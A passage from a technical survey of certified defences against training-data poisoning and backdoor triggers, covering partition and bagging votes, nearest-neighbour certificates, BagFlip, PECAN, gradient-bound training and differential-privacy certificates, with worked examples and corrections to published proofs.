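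If the winner has $s_A$ votes and the runner-up $s_B$, the certified radius is

$$\left\lceil \frac{s_A - s_B + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the winner would also win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 3,500 neighbours of a test image have the label 3 and 500 have the label 8, and an 8 would win a tie. The radius is 1,499. The certificate is exact arithmetic on a single vote, with no sampling and no failure probability. The kNN version needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally distant neighbours, and that rule must not let a poisoned example change the order of the clean ones. A hash of each example's content provides such a rule.

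In kNN, an insertion, a removal and a modification can each move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. An inserted example close to the test image pushes out the furthest neighbour, and a removed neighbour is replaced by the next-nearest example. A modification can also change only one neighbour's vote.

In rNN, an insertion only adds a vote and a removal only takes one away, while a modification can do both. The vote in the example would therefore withstand a symmetric difference of 2,999 in rNN but only 1,499 in kNN. These figures follow from the proof, although the paper gives only the edit radius.

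The rNN version also allows a collective certificate for several test inputs. Suppose the attacker can modify 100 examples, and two test images with the predicted labels 3 and 8 each have a vote gap of 180. Either image alone is vulnerable, because 100 modifications can narrow a gap by 200. To fool both, the attacker could at best place all 100 new examples where they count against both images. This would leave each image with a gap of 80, which only removals can close. But removing a 3 takes no vote from the image predicted as 8, so the attacker would need 160 removals and has only 100, which means at least one prediction survives. The argument fails for kNN, where an insertion can also push out one of the winner's votes.

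On MNIST, at 1,000 poisoned examples, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's. The comparison counts each modification as two changed votes for DPA, so DPA, with 2,500 partitions, can withstand at most 625 modifications. Its certified accuracy at 1,000 must therefore be zero, which puts rNN at about 41% and bagging at about 18%. The collective certificate accounts for 15.1 points of rNN's result.

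Chen and colleagues calculate collective certificates for bagging with any base classifier. They search for the attack that changes the most predictions at once. This is an integer programming problem, which they split into smaller parts to save time. On CIFAR-10 with 50 hash-based bags, this raised certified accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9% at a budget of two insertions or removals, and from 38.8% to 43.4% at twelve. A modification again counts as two toward the budget.

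Nearest-neighbour voting works only if examples that are close together usually have the same label, which is rarely true of raw photographs. The main experiments in the nearest-neighbour study use features that a fixed formula computes from edges in the image, since an attacker could have poisoned a pretrained network. Replacing these with features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, raised kNN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43 percentage points at 500 poisoned examples. The budget of 500 applies only to the CIFAR-10 training set, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who tampered with CLIP's training data.

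## Certifying against attackers who can only alter existing examples

Suppose a company owns photographs and pays outside workers to label them. A dishonest worker can enter wrong labels but cannot add, delete or edit photographs. A defence for this company does not have to cover insertions or removals, and it can treat the photographs as trusted.

In plain bagging, ruling out insertions and removals does not by itself strengthen the certificate, because modifications are already the worst case. Stronger certificates come from further assumptions that are possible when attackers can only alter existing examples, such as that part of each altered example stays intact or that the example moves only a limited distance.

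### Changed labels

The most limited of these attackers can change only labels. Rosenfeld's defence, which averages over models trained with randomly flipped labels, counts each changed label once. Suppose each label in a two-class task has a 40% chance of being flipped. Changing one label then raises the probability of any noisy training set by a factor of at most 60/40, or 1.5. With 200 changed labels, a class that would otherwise receive one vote in 100 million could, in the worst case, win a majority.

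No defender could confirm such a small share by sampling, so instead of training noisy models, Rosenfeld's method uses linear classifiers, for which the defender can calculate the effect of the noise. In least-squares regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so random flips turn it into a sum of independent random terms. Standard inequalities limit how often such a sum changes sign. Levine and Feizi point out that the certificate is deterministic and that the linear classifier can use features a neural network has learned from the images without their labels. At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were certified against 175 label changes. On MNIST, the median certified radius was below 200 label changes and clean accuracy was below 60%.

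Levine and Feizi improved on these figures with a semi-supervised version of DPA, their partition vote. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort all the training images by pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them out in turn to $k$ partitions, so that an image's position in the sorted list determines its partition.
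3. Train each base classifier on all the images without labels, plus the labels in its own partition.
4. Take the vote and calculate the radius with DPA's formula.

A changed label affects neither the images nor their order, so it can change only one vote.

| Dataset | $k$ | Base classifier accuracy, DPA | Base classifier accuracy, semi-supervised | Clean accuracy of the semi-supervised vote | Median radius in label changes |
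|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

The trusted images help most on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 partitions, each base classifier gets only 50 labelled photographs, which are too few to learn from alone but much more useful to a network that has already learned features from all 50,000 images. With 50 and 250 partitions, the medians almost reach the ceiling of $k/2$. On the German traffic signs, Levine and Feizi used 400 partitions and obtained a median of 176 label changes and a clean accuracy of 95.80%.

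Most semi-supervised methods process the unlabelled data throughout training, so training $k$ base classifiers would mean processing the whole dataset $k$ times. Levine and Feizi instead learn the features once and share them among all the base classifiers.

They also built a version specifically for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. It classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and each of these had a certified radius of at least 5,952 label changes, or 46% of the 13,007 training labels. Rosenfeld's best certified accuracy on the same task was below 70%.

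### Why one inserted image voids the guarantee

The semi-supervised certificate requires the images to stay unchanged. For example, if six images, A to F in sorted order, are divided into three partitions, an attacker could insert an image X that sorts between B and C.

| Partition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | A, C, F |
| 2 | B, E | B, D |
| 3 | C, F | X, E |

One insertion has changed all three partitions, so it can change all three votes. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, inserting an image halfway down the list would shift about 30,000 others and change every partition.

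Assigning images by a hash of their content would keep the partitions stable, but the certificate would still be invalid because every base classifier also learns from the full set of unlabelled images. Adding or editing one image can change the features the classifiers share. A defender who can't rule out tampering with the images should use ordinary DPA, despite its lower accuracy.

### Exact certificates for labels

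For some learners, one can calculate the true effect of changed labels instead of assuming the worst case. Rose and Oprea report that Sabanayagam and others (2025) and Gosch and others (2026) certify graph neural networks and support vector machines using linear programming and the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide neural networks train.

The kernel replaces the network with a table of similarities between examples. Changing a label doesn't affect these similarities, so the only unknown is which labels the attacker changes, and a solver can search over those choices. EnsembleCert does this for each base classifier in a partition vote. However, the kernel describes only infinitely wide networks exactly, so a network of ordinary width may behave differently.

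### A few examples, each changed a little

A subtler attacker can be described by limiting both the number of altered examples and the change to each. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) lets the attacker alter up to $r$ training examples and change at most $s$ features of each. In one version, the label counts as one of the features. Feature values must come from a fixed list, such as black and white for a pixel. Even with these limits, the attacker can choose from more than $10^{30}$ possible poisoned datasets when $r = 10$ and the training set has 1,000 examples.

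BagFlip trains each model on a random bag of examples, as in bagging, and also randomly changes some of their features or labels. A bag may contain none of the examples the attacker altered. If it does contain one, the random changes may hide the attacker's change.

A small example shows how random sampling and random colour changes work together. The training set has two images, each a single black or white pixel, and the attacker changes the colour of the second. The defender draws one image at random and keeps its colour with 80% probability.

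| Result of the draw | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| First image, colour kept | 40% | 40% |
| First image, colour flipped | 10% | 10% |
| Second image, in its original colour | 40% | 10% |
| Second image, in the opposite colour | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the winning class receives 95% of the votes after clean training. The other class has 5%, and in the worst case all of its votes come from the last row, where the attack quadruples the probability. Its share then grows to 20%, so the winning class still wins with 80%.

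Plain bagging could not certify this prediction with the same vote shares. Half of the draws contain the altered image, and without noise the proof has to count all of them as votes for the other class, which could then reach 55%. Assuming equal vote shares favours noise, however, because adding noise usually reduces the winner's share.

For real datasets, the calculation also follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It ranks the possible draws by how much the attack increases their probability and assigns the highest-ranked draws to the losing class. There are far too many draws to list, but their ranking depends only on the number of features in which a draw matches the clean data minus the number in which it matches the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues can therefore sort the draws into groups, and the number of groups grows only in proportion to $k^2 d$, where $k$ is now the size of a bag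 and $d$ is the number of features.

Treating the label as a feature also restricts the method. Rose and Oprea note that BagFlip can certify label changes only if labels and features have the same number of possible values. It can't do so for black-and-white images in ten classes, for example.

### A budget with four limits

Rose and Oprea remove this restriction by giving each part of the attack its own limit. Their budget, which excludes insertions and removals, has four parts:

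- the number $m$ of training examples that the attacker may alter
- the distance $\varepsilon_f$ by which the features of each altered example may move
- the size $\varepsilon_l$ of the change to each altered label
- the distance $\varepsilon_{te}$ by which the attacker may move the test input, to add a trigger

The usual single radius does not suit such a budget, because a tighter limit on one part can allow a looser limit on another. Rose and Oprea therefore look for every combination of limits under which the prediction is safe. Earlier budgets are special cases of this one. It becomes the budget for plain bagging with modifications if the attacker can change features and labels in any way but cannot change the test input, and Rosenfeld's budget if the attacker can change only labels.

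Their defence draws a bag of $k$ examples with replacement and can then add noise to the features, the labels and the test input. To certify a prediction, they need to know how far an attack can shift the distribution of these noisy bags. There are too many possible bags to calculate this directly.

Because the dataset's size is fixed, the defender draws the same positions with the same probability whether the data are clean or poisoned, so each clean draw has a poisoned counterpart. Rose and Oprea show that the distance between the two overall distributions is at most the average distance between the paired draws. This holds for all $f$-divergences, a large family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

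Gaussian noise makes the average easy to calculate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker may move each of $m$ images by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. If a bag contains $s$ altered images, the whole bag has moved by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$. The total variation distance, which is the largest change the attack can make to the probability of any event, is then at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon\sqrt{s}/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Since $s$ follows a binomial distribution, the bound for all bags is

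$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

The winner loses at most a share $\tau$ of the votes and the runner-up gains at most $\tau$, so a vote gap of more than $2\tau$ certifies the prediction. The sum has only $k+1$ terms because all bags with the same number of altered images have the same bound.

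The following values are for 300 altered images out of 60,000, bags of 100 and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ per image | Distance for a bag with one altered image | Bound $\tau$ for all bags | Sufficient vote gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 16.5% | 33 points |
| 1 | 68% | 28.5% | 57 points |
| 2 | 95% | 38.0% | 76 points |
| no limit | 100% | 39.4% | 79 points |

The last row gives the ordinary bagging certificate. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the noise hides almost nothing, and the required gap is nearly as large as with no limit. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in their MNIST experiments, which used this bag size and noise level. Their certified radius was much larger than plain bagging's at $\varepsilon = 1$ but almost equal by $\varepsilon = 2$.

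A change of 2 is equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white, so the feature limit helps only against very slight changes. More noise would cover larger changes but make the images harder to classify. Rose and Oprea recommend bagging without feature noise when attackers can change an image substantially.

### What a trigger adds

Bagging can't reduce the models' exposure to a trigger, because every model receives the test input. In the formula, $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$ becomes $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 s + \varepsilon_{te}^2}$, so even a bag with no altered images contributes to the bound.

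Total variation is too crude for this case. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a trigger of length 1 gives a distance of 68% even if the attacker alters no training images. To certify a prediction, the vote gap would have to exceed twice this distance, which is impossible because that is more than 100%. The true effect depends on a class's initial share of the votes. A runner-up with 2% of the votes could rise to at most 48%, while the total variation bound allows 70%.

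Rose and Oprea therefore use measures called hockey-stick divergences. For a chosen number $\beta$, the divergence is the most by which any event's probability after the attack can exceed $\beta$ times its probability before it. (For $\beta$ below 1, the definition also subtracts a constant.) Divergences at large $\beta$ limit how much more likely rare events can become, which matters when the vote is one-sided. Knowing the exact divergence for every $\beta$ would give the best certificate that vote shares alone allow.

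The averaging step can still make the certificate too cautious. Its result is the same as if an observer could see which positions the defender drew, but noise partly hides them. Rose and Oprea show that averaging does not weaken the certificate for plain bagging if all the examples are distinct. They also reproduce BagFlip's certificates exactly and note that, because of the same excess caution, models trained with BagFlip may be more robust than those certificates show.

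In a test of attacks with triggers on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, the attacker could move each altered image and the test image by a distance of 1 but could not change labels. With 2% of the training images altered, the proposed method kept more than 45% certified accuracy. RAB, which adds noise to the full training set, kept only trivial certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the images were altered.

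The size of the bags explains the difference. When 2% of the images are altered, RAB has to hide about 260 of them at once, a combined change of about 16. A bag of 100 contains two on average, a combined change of about 1.4. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because always answering "1" would give a certified accuracy of just over 50%.

Rose and Oprea also compared Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise when the attacker could alter only training images. Gaussian noise usually certified the most. Uniform noise was competitive only when the budget limited the sum of all pixel changes and the attacker altered less than about 1.2% of the images. Under the same kind of limit, Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian, but only when the attacker altered at least about 1.5% of the images.

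Label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. A wrong label removes the only indication of what an image shows, while blurring the image leaves much of its information intact. In the task of telling 1s from 7s, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the training set.

### Certifying triggers without giving up insertions

A defence against triggers can also cover insertions and removals. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) combines DPA with an existing method for certifying test inputs and, like DPA, measures changes to the training set by symmetric difference.

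PECAN trains one network on each partition. For each test input, it then checks each network separately to see whether any permitted trigger could change that network's answer. In most of the experiments, the check uses CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates upper and lower limits on a network's outputs over all permitted inputs. If the check can't prove that the answer is stable, the network abstains, even though the answer may be stable.

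Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the winner, $N_2$ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. If the winner also wins ties, the certified radius is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

If the predicted class loses ties, the numerator is smaller by one. The formula assumes that a trigger could make every abstaining network vote for the runner-up.

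Suppose 70 of 100 filters label a message "spam" and 30 "not spam", and the check fails for five of the 70 and three of the 30. Then $N_1 = 65$, $N_2 = 27$ and $N_3 = 8$, which gives a radius of 15 if "spam" wins ties. DPA's radius for the same vote is 20, but its certificate does not cover triggers. Each uncertified vote for the winner reduces the radius by one, while an uncertified vote for the other class does not change it. If the numerator is negative, a trigger might succeed even with a clean training set, and PECAN gives no certificate.

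Zhang and colleagues define the runner-up as the class with the second most votes before the check. This can overstate the radius, but only with three or more classes. Suppose the winner has ten certified votes, the second class has three votes that all fail the check, and a third class has two certified votes. The formula gives a radius of 3. But a trigger could turn the three abstaining networks to the third class, and three poisoned examples could turn three of the winner's votes to it. The third class would then win by 8 votes to 7. To be safe, an implementation should set $N_2$ to the largest number of certified votes for any rival, which gives a radius of 2 here.

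In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, PECAN certified more test inputs than BagFlip, with similar clean accuracy, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples and 2,351 features per program. The attacker could change one feature of the test input. In the training set, BagFlip's certificate covered changes to only one feature of each altered example, while PECAN's covered arbitrary replacements. Symmetric difference counts an altered example as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so Zhang and colleagues required twice the radius from PECAN.

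BagFlip gave meaningful results only on MNIST, because models for the other two datasets could not tolerate the noise it needs. Its certificates took hours to compute, compared with seconds for PECAN.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against actual attacks. It reduced the average success rate of the BadNets patch attack from 90.24% to 0.67%. For an attack that makes malware resemble harmless software, the rate fell from 66.37% to 2.19%. These rates count only errors on inputs whose certified radius is large enough for the attack and treat all other inputs as abstentions, so the low figures do not mean that PECAN classified nearly all of the triggered inputs correctly.

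### Bounds on the training run itself

Voting defences need many models and provide no guarantee for a single network trained in the usual way. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate which parameters such a network could have ended up with. Their framework covers limited changes to existing examples, as well as removals and additions.

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, every training example contributes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the parameters, and the training procedure moves the parameters against the sum or average of these gradients. The simplest version of Abstract Gradient Training keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter instead of a single value. After every step, it widens the limits to include every value that a permitted attack could have produced.

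Take a model with one weight, which starts at 0, and a rule that limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. Without such a rule, a single arbitrary example could move the weight by any amount. Four training examples have gradients of −1, −0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, which add up to −1.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.18. An attacker who can make one change could have produced the following weights instead:

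| Permitted change | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| One removal | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| One modification | −0.02 | 0.30 |

If a positive weight means "spam", the answer after this step is safe against one insertion or one removal, but not against one modification, which is a removal plus an insertion.

The next training step starts from a range of parameters, so each gradient also has a range, and the limits widen further. At the end of training, the defender checks whether every set of parameters within the limits gives the same prediction. If so, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. The same limits hold for all test inputs, so the defender calculates them only once.

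The method is sound but incomplete, meaning it never certifies an unsafe prediction but may fail to certify a safe one. This is partly because it bounds each parameter separately. Two weights may reach their most extreme values under different attacks, but the final check has to allow for both extremes at once. The resulting overestimates tend to grow with each layer and training step, so the bounds are most useful for small networks and short training runs.

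Sosnin and colleagues also calculate tighter limits with mixed-integer programming, optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. They note that earlier work by Lorenz and others had used it only for a single training step and small changes to all the training examples.

Another approach is to encode the attack, every training step and the final prediction as constraints in one program, so that a solver can account for which parameter values can occur together. If the solver finishes, it either finds a poisoned dataset within the budget that changes the prediction or proves that none exists. The 2026 paper *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* takes this kind of approach.

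Exact certification is difficult because the program needs so many variables. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. To describe each unit exactly, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each training example at each training step. A network with ten such units, trained for ten steps on 100 examples, needs 10,000 of these variables, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with their number. Exact certification is therefore realistic only for networks much smaller than the image classifiers in the voting experiments.

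## Certifying through differential privacy

A defender can also limit the influence of each training example by adding noise during training. Differential privacy measures how well the noise hides any one example, and the same measure yields a poisoning certificate.

A differentially private learner $M$ is random, so training it on a dataset $D$ produces one of many possible models. The definition limits how far the distribution of these models can shift between neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single record. For all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of models,

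$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The guarantee is called pure when $\delta = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, pure privacy means that changing one record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. The limit also applies to predictions, because a prediction depends on the training data only through the model. If training on $D$ gives a filter that labels a message "spam" with probability 50%, training on a neighbouring dataset gives one that does so with probability at most 55.3%.

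### Which datasets count as neighbours

Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset has one more record than the other, so their symmetric difference is 1. Under the replace-one relation, both have the same size and differ in one record, so their edit distance is 1 and their symmetric difference is 2.

Papers on poisoning use both the add-or-remove and the replace-one definitions of neighbouring datasets. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, define neighbours by a symmetric difference of 1. Sosnin and colleagues, whose Abstract Gradient Training also covers privacy, define them by the replacement of one item. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, let the attacker add, delete or modify an item and count each as one change.

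### From privacy to a certified radius

An attack of $m$ changes is a chain of $m$ steps between neighbours. Under pure privacy, each step multiplies a probability by a factor between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $m$ steps multiply it by a factor between $e^{-m\varepsilon}$ and $e^{m\varepsilon}$. This is called group privacy.

Suppose the most likely label for a message has probability $p_A$ over the randomness of training, and the runner-up has $p_B$. After $m$ changes, the first is still at least $e^{-m\varepsilon}p_A$ and the second is at most $e^{m\varepsilon}p_B$. The prediction therefore stays the same if

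$$p_A > e^{2m\varepsilon}\,p_B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m < \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 10.99, so the certificate covers ten steps. The neighbour relation determines what a step is:

| Neighbour relation for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Insertions or removals covered | Replacements covered |
|---|---|---|
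| Add or remove one record | 10 | 5 |
| Replace one record | 0 | 10 |
| Add, remove or replace one record | 10 | 10 |

Replace-one, like any replacement-only budget, doesn't cover insertions, so a certificate must specify the neighbour relation as well as $\varepsilon$. If a mail provider assumed add-or-remove when its software guaranteed only replace-one, it would wrongly claim to be protected against ten forged reports added to its training set.

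The formula is also conservative, because it bounds the two labels' probabilities separately. With only two labels, the winner loses exactly as much probability as the runner-up gains. The runner-up's probability after $m$ changes is at most $0.1\,e^{0.1m}$, which stays below one half through $m = 16$. Under add-or-remove, the same vote is therefore safe against 16 insertions or removals, or eight replacements.

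### When δ is not zero

Training methods based on Gaussian noise satisfy the definition only with a positive $\delta$, so the pure formula does not apply to them. Each step along the chain adds another $\delta$, and later steps magnify the earlier ones. After $m$ steps the total is

$$\delta_m = \delta\,\frac{e^{m\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1},$$

and the condition becomes

$$p_A > e^{2m\varepsilon}\,p_B + (1 + e^{m\varepsilon})\,\delta_m.$$

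In the example, $\delta = 0.01$ reduces the radius from ten to eight, while a more typical $\delta$ of 0.00001 leaves it at ten. Even this smaller value matters when the vote is nearly unanimous. If $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$, the formula for pure differential privacy puts no limit on the radius, but the correct formula, which includes $\delta$, limits it to 46.

### A bound on the attacker's expected gain

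Ma and colleagues were interested in what an attacker can achieve overall. They describe the attacker's goal by a cost, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make the expected cost $J$ as small as possible. If the cost is never negative and the learner has pure privacy, group privacy gives

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

for any attack of $k$ changes. To halve the expected cost, the attacker needs at least seven changes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but possibly only one at $\varepsilon = 1$. With a positive $\delta$, the theorem also requires an upper limit on the cost, and it no longer rules out that enough changes could reduce the cost to zero.

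This guarantee needs only one trained model and no vote. But it applies to an average over the noise, and often over many test inputs too, so it gives no certified radius for any individual prediction.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks to see how much protection remains at larger budgets. They first attacked a logistic regression with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trained on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker altered between 20 and 100 records to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal, and pushed the expected cost below the level needed for that misclassification. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the cost to fall by a factor of about 22,000 at 100 changes. In a second test, on 1,598 red wines with $\varepsilon = 1$, altering 100 records made the learner overrate a poor wine.

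The attacks still did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the bound ignores how the particular learner works or because their attacks were too weak.

### Individual predictions and the sampled Gaussian mechanism

Liu and colleagues extended this approach to pointwise certificates. They train with the sampled Gaussian mechanism, the basis of DP-SGD, a common private training method. At each step, every example enters the batch with probability $q$. The learner computes a gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so one example can shift the sum of the gradients by at most that length. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

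Liu and colleagues track the effect of many noisy steps with Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and gives tighter totals than adding up pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the divergence of order $\alpha$ between training on clean and on poisoned data is at most $\varepsilon$, an outcome with probability $p$ on one dataset has a probability of at most $(e^{\varepsilon}p)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ on the other. Applying this limit to the winner and the runner-up gives the certificate.

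They estimated the votes from 1,000 models for MNIST, 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, each trained on 10,000 of the images. On Fashion-MNIST they report 52.21% certified accuracy at a radius of 80, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods they tested, which included bagging and DPA.

Saxena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* that these figures depend on a faulty theorem. The theorem accounts for the higher chance that a batch contains at least one of $r$ poisoned examples, but not for the larger shift in the sum when it contains several. At $q = 1$, for example, every batch contains the whole dataset, so the theorem gives the same bound for 80 poisoned examples as for one, although 80 can shift the sum 80 times as far.

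With 80 insertions and batches of about 128 from 60,000 images, 84.3% of batches contain no inserted example, 14.4% contain one and 1.3% contain more. The faulty theorem treats batches with more than one inserted example as if they had only one. Saxena and colleagues repair the proof by assuming a shift of 80 whenever a batch contains any inserted example. This assumption is safe but very pessimistic, and the published radii still lack a valid proof.

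Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about the unit of attack size. They define the budget as a symmetric difference but describe it as the smallest number of operations, including modifications. Their proof compares a dataset with the same dataset plus $r$ examples, so a modification should count as two. In bagging's radius, a modification counts as one, so the two methods' curves show different guarantees.

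### Privacy profiles

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes a learner only roughly, because the same learner satisfies the definition for many pairs. A privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ lists the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. It contains the same information as the hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea use for replacement-only attackers. Saxena and colleagues prove that a prediction is safe if

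$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_B - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The first term is the smallest share the winner can have after the attack, and the second is the smallest combined share of all labels other than the runner-up. If the terms add to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. Here $\varepsilon$ can take any real value, including negative ones. For the pure example above, the condition gives the radius of 16 rather than 10.

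For DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues measure attack size as insertions plus removals. They divide a budget of $R$ into $R+1$ cases, from no insertions and $R$ removals to $R$ insertions and no removals, and certify each case with its own profile. Each profile uses the actual probabilities that a batch contains none, one or several of the poisoned examples. The resulting certificate is the best possible for this mechanism if the defender knows nothing about the model except its vote probabilities.

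They also observed that, at the noise levels they used, each training step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/q$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level relative to the gradient limit. Over $T$ steps this gives an approximate radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2q\sqrt{T}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

which has the same form as the smoothing certificate for a single image. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used $\sigma = 3$ and batches of about 128 from 50,000 images. For eight passes through the data and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula gives about 26 insertions or removals, or 13 replacements. Training four times as long would halve the radius.

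In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this analysis certified more than the Rényi approach. Both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificate again depends on that network being trustworthy. Saxena and colleagues kept the network's normalisation constants fixed so that one example could not alter the gradients of others in its batch.

Profiles make it possible to combine different kinds of randomness, for example to cover a trigger as well as poisoned training data. Saxena and colleagues treat DPA as a learner that picks one of its $N$ partitions at random. If $R$ partitions have changed and noise on the test input has the profile $\delta_b$, the combined profile is

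$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose 90% of the votes from 100 partitions are for "1" on a noisy image and 10% are for "7". An attacker who changes ten partitions could reduce the share for "1" to 80%. If the attacker also adds a trigger half as long as the standard deviation of the noise, the guaranteed share is still about 69%.

The theorem counts a substitution as one change, but with DPA's usual hash $R$ has to be the symmetric difference.

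### The price of the noise

More noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy on clean data. Liu and colleagues found that harder datasets tolerate less noise, and they recommend searching for the best combination of noise, batch size and gradient limit. If a provider runs this search on the reports it has received, the search also counts towards its privacy calculation.

The certificate also applies to the most likely label over all possible training runs, which a single trained filter may not return. In the pure example, one filter in ten gives the other label even with clean data. After ten insertions, that share could rise to 27%. A provider that deploys one filter therefore gets only a limit on the probability of a changed label. It has to train many filters and take a vote to get a certified radius. Liu and colleagues expect the extra training to restrict their method to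 systems especially sensitive to attack. As with bagging, the guarantee requires that the attacker not know the random draws in advance. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not its values.

Training many filters also weakens the privacy of the data. Each run uses the reports again, so 1,000 runs with pure privacy $\varepsilon$ guarantee only $1{,}000\varepsilon$ in total. The poisoning certificate remains valid because it depends on the privacy of a single run, but the provider can't advertise that run's $\varepsilon$ as the ensemble's privacy level.

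## Reading and comparing published certificates

To interpret a result such as "46% certified accuracy at 10 poisoned examples", the reader needs to know which dataset the changes start from, what counts as one change, whether the attacker has ten changes for each test input or ten in total, and whether the guarantee is certain or only very likely. These details usually appear in a paper's definitions and experimental set-up, but seldom next to the headline figure.

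### Clean or received data as the reference

Theorems usually start from the clean training set, but a mail provider can also apply Levine and Feizi's formula to the reports it received, because the symmetric difference between two sets is the same whichever set comes first.

However, the attack may already have narrowed the vote. Each insertion or removal can lower DPA's radius by at most one, so a prediction with a radius of 20 on clean data still has a radius of at least 12 after eight changes, enough to cover them. After 12 changes, the radius may be only eight, so the provider can no longer prove that the label is unchanged, even though it is. To guarantee a proof after an attack of size $r$, the provider needs a clean radius of at least $2r$.

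On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, DPA's certified accuracy is 46.44% at a budget of 10 and 19.36% at 20. After any attack of ten insertions, at least 46.44% of the test images keep their correct label. But a defender who has only the poisoned data is guaranteed to certify the correct label at a radius of 10 for only 19.36% of the test images.

A large radius on received data is not evidence that the data are clean. Suppose 70 of 100 filters would have labelled a message "spam", but a spammer adds 40 forged reports that change 40 of those votes to "not spam". The wrong label now leads by 70 to 30 and has a certified radius of at least 19. The certificate is valid, but it does not cover the clean dataset, which differs from the received one by 40 reports.

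If the attacker can make only one kind of change, the provider also has to reverse the operation. If the attacker only inserted examples, the received set contains the whole clean set, so only removals are needed to get from the received set back to the clean one. For bagging, the provider therefore applies the removal formula to the received data. The following radii are for 60,000 received examples, bags of 100 and a vote gap of 0.8.

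| What the attacker did | What leads back to the clean set | Radius around the received set |
|---|---|---|
| Only inserted examples | Removals | 957 |
| Only removed examples | Insertions | 353 |
| Only modified examples | Modifications | 305 |

Around a clean set, the same vote would withstand only 353 insertions. The two figures differ because, before an attack, the proof has to allow for anything that inserted examples might do to the models. Once the data have arrived, the provider has trained on those examples and counted the votes, so it only has to consider what would happen without them.

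A provider who uses the wrong formula can overstate the guarantee. If a spammer suppressed genuine reports, the clean set contains examples the provider never saw, and these might have changed many votes. Claiming a radius of 957 in this case would overstate it by 604.

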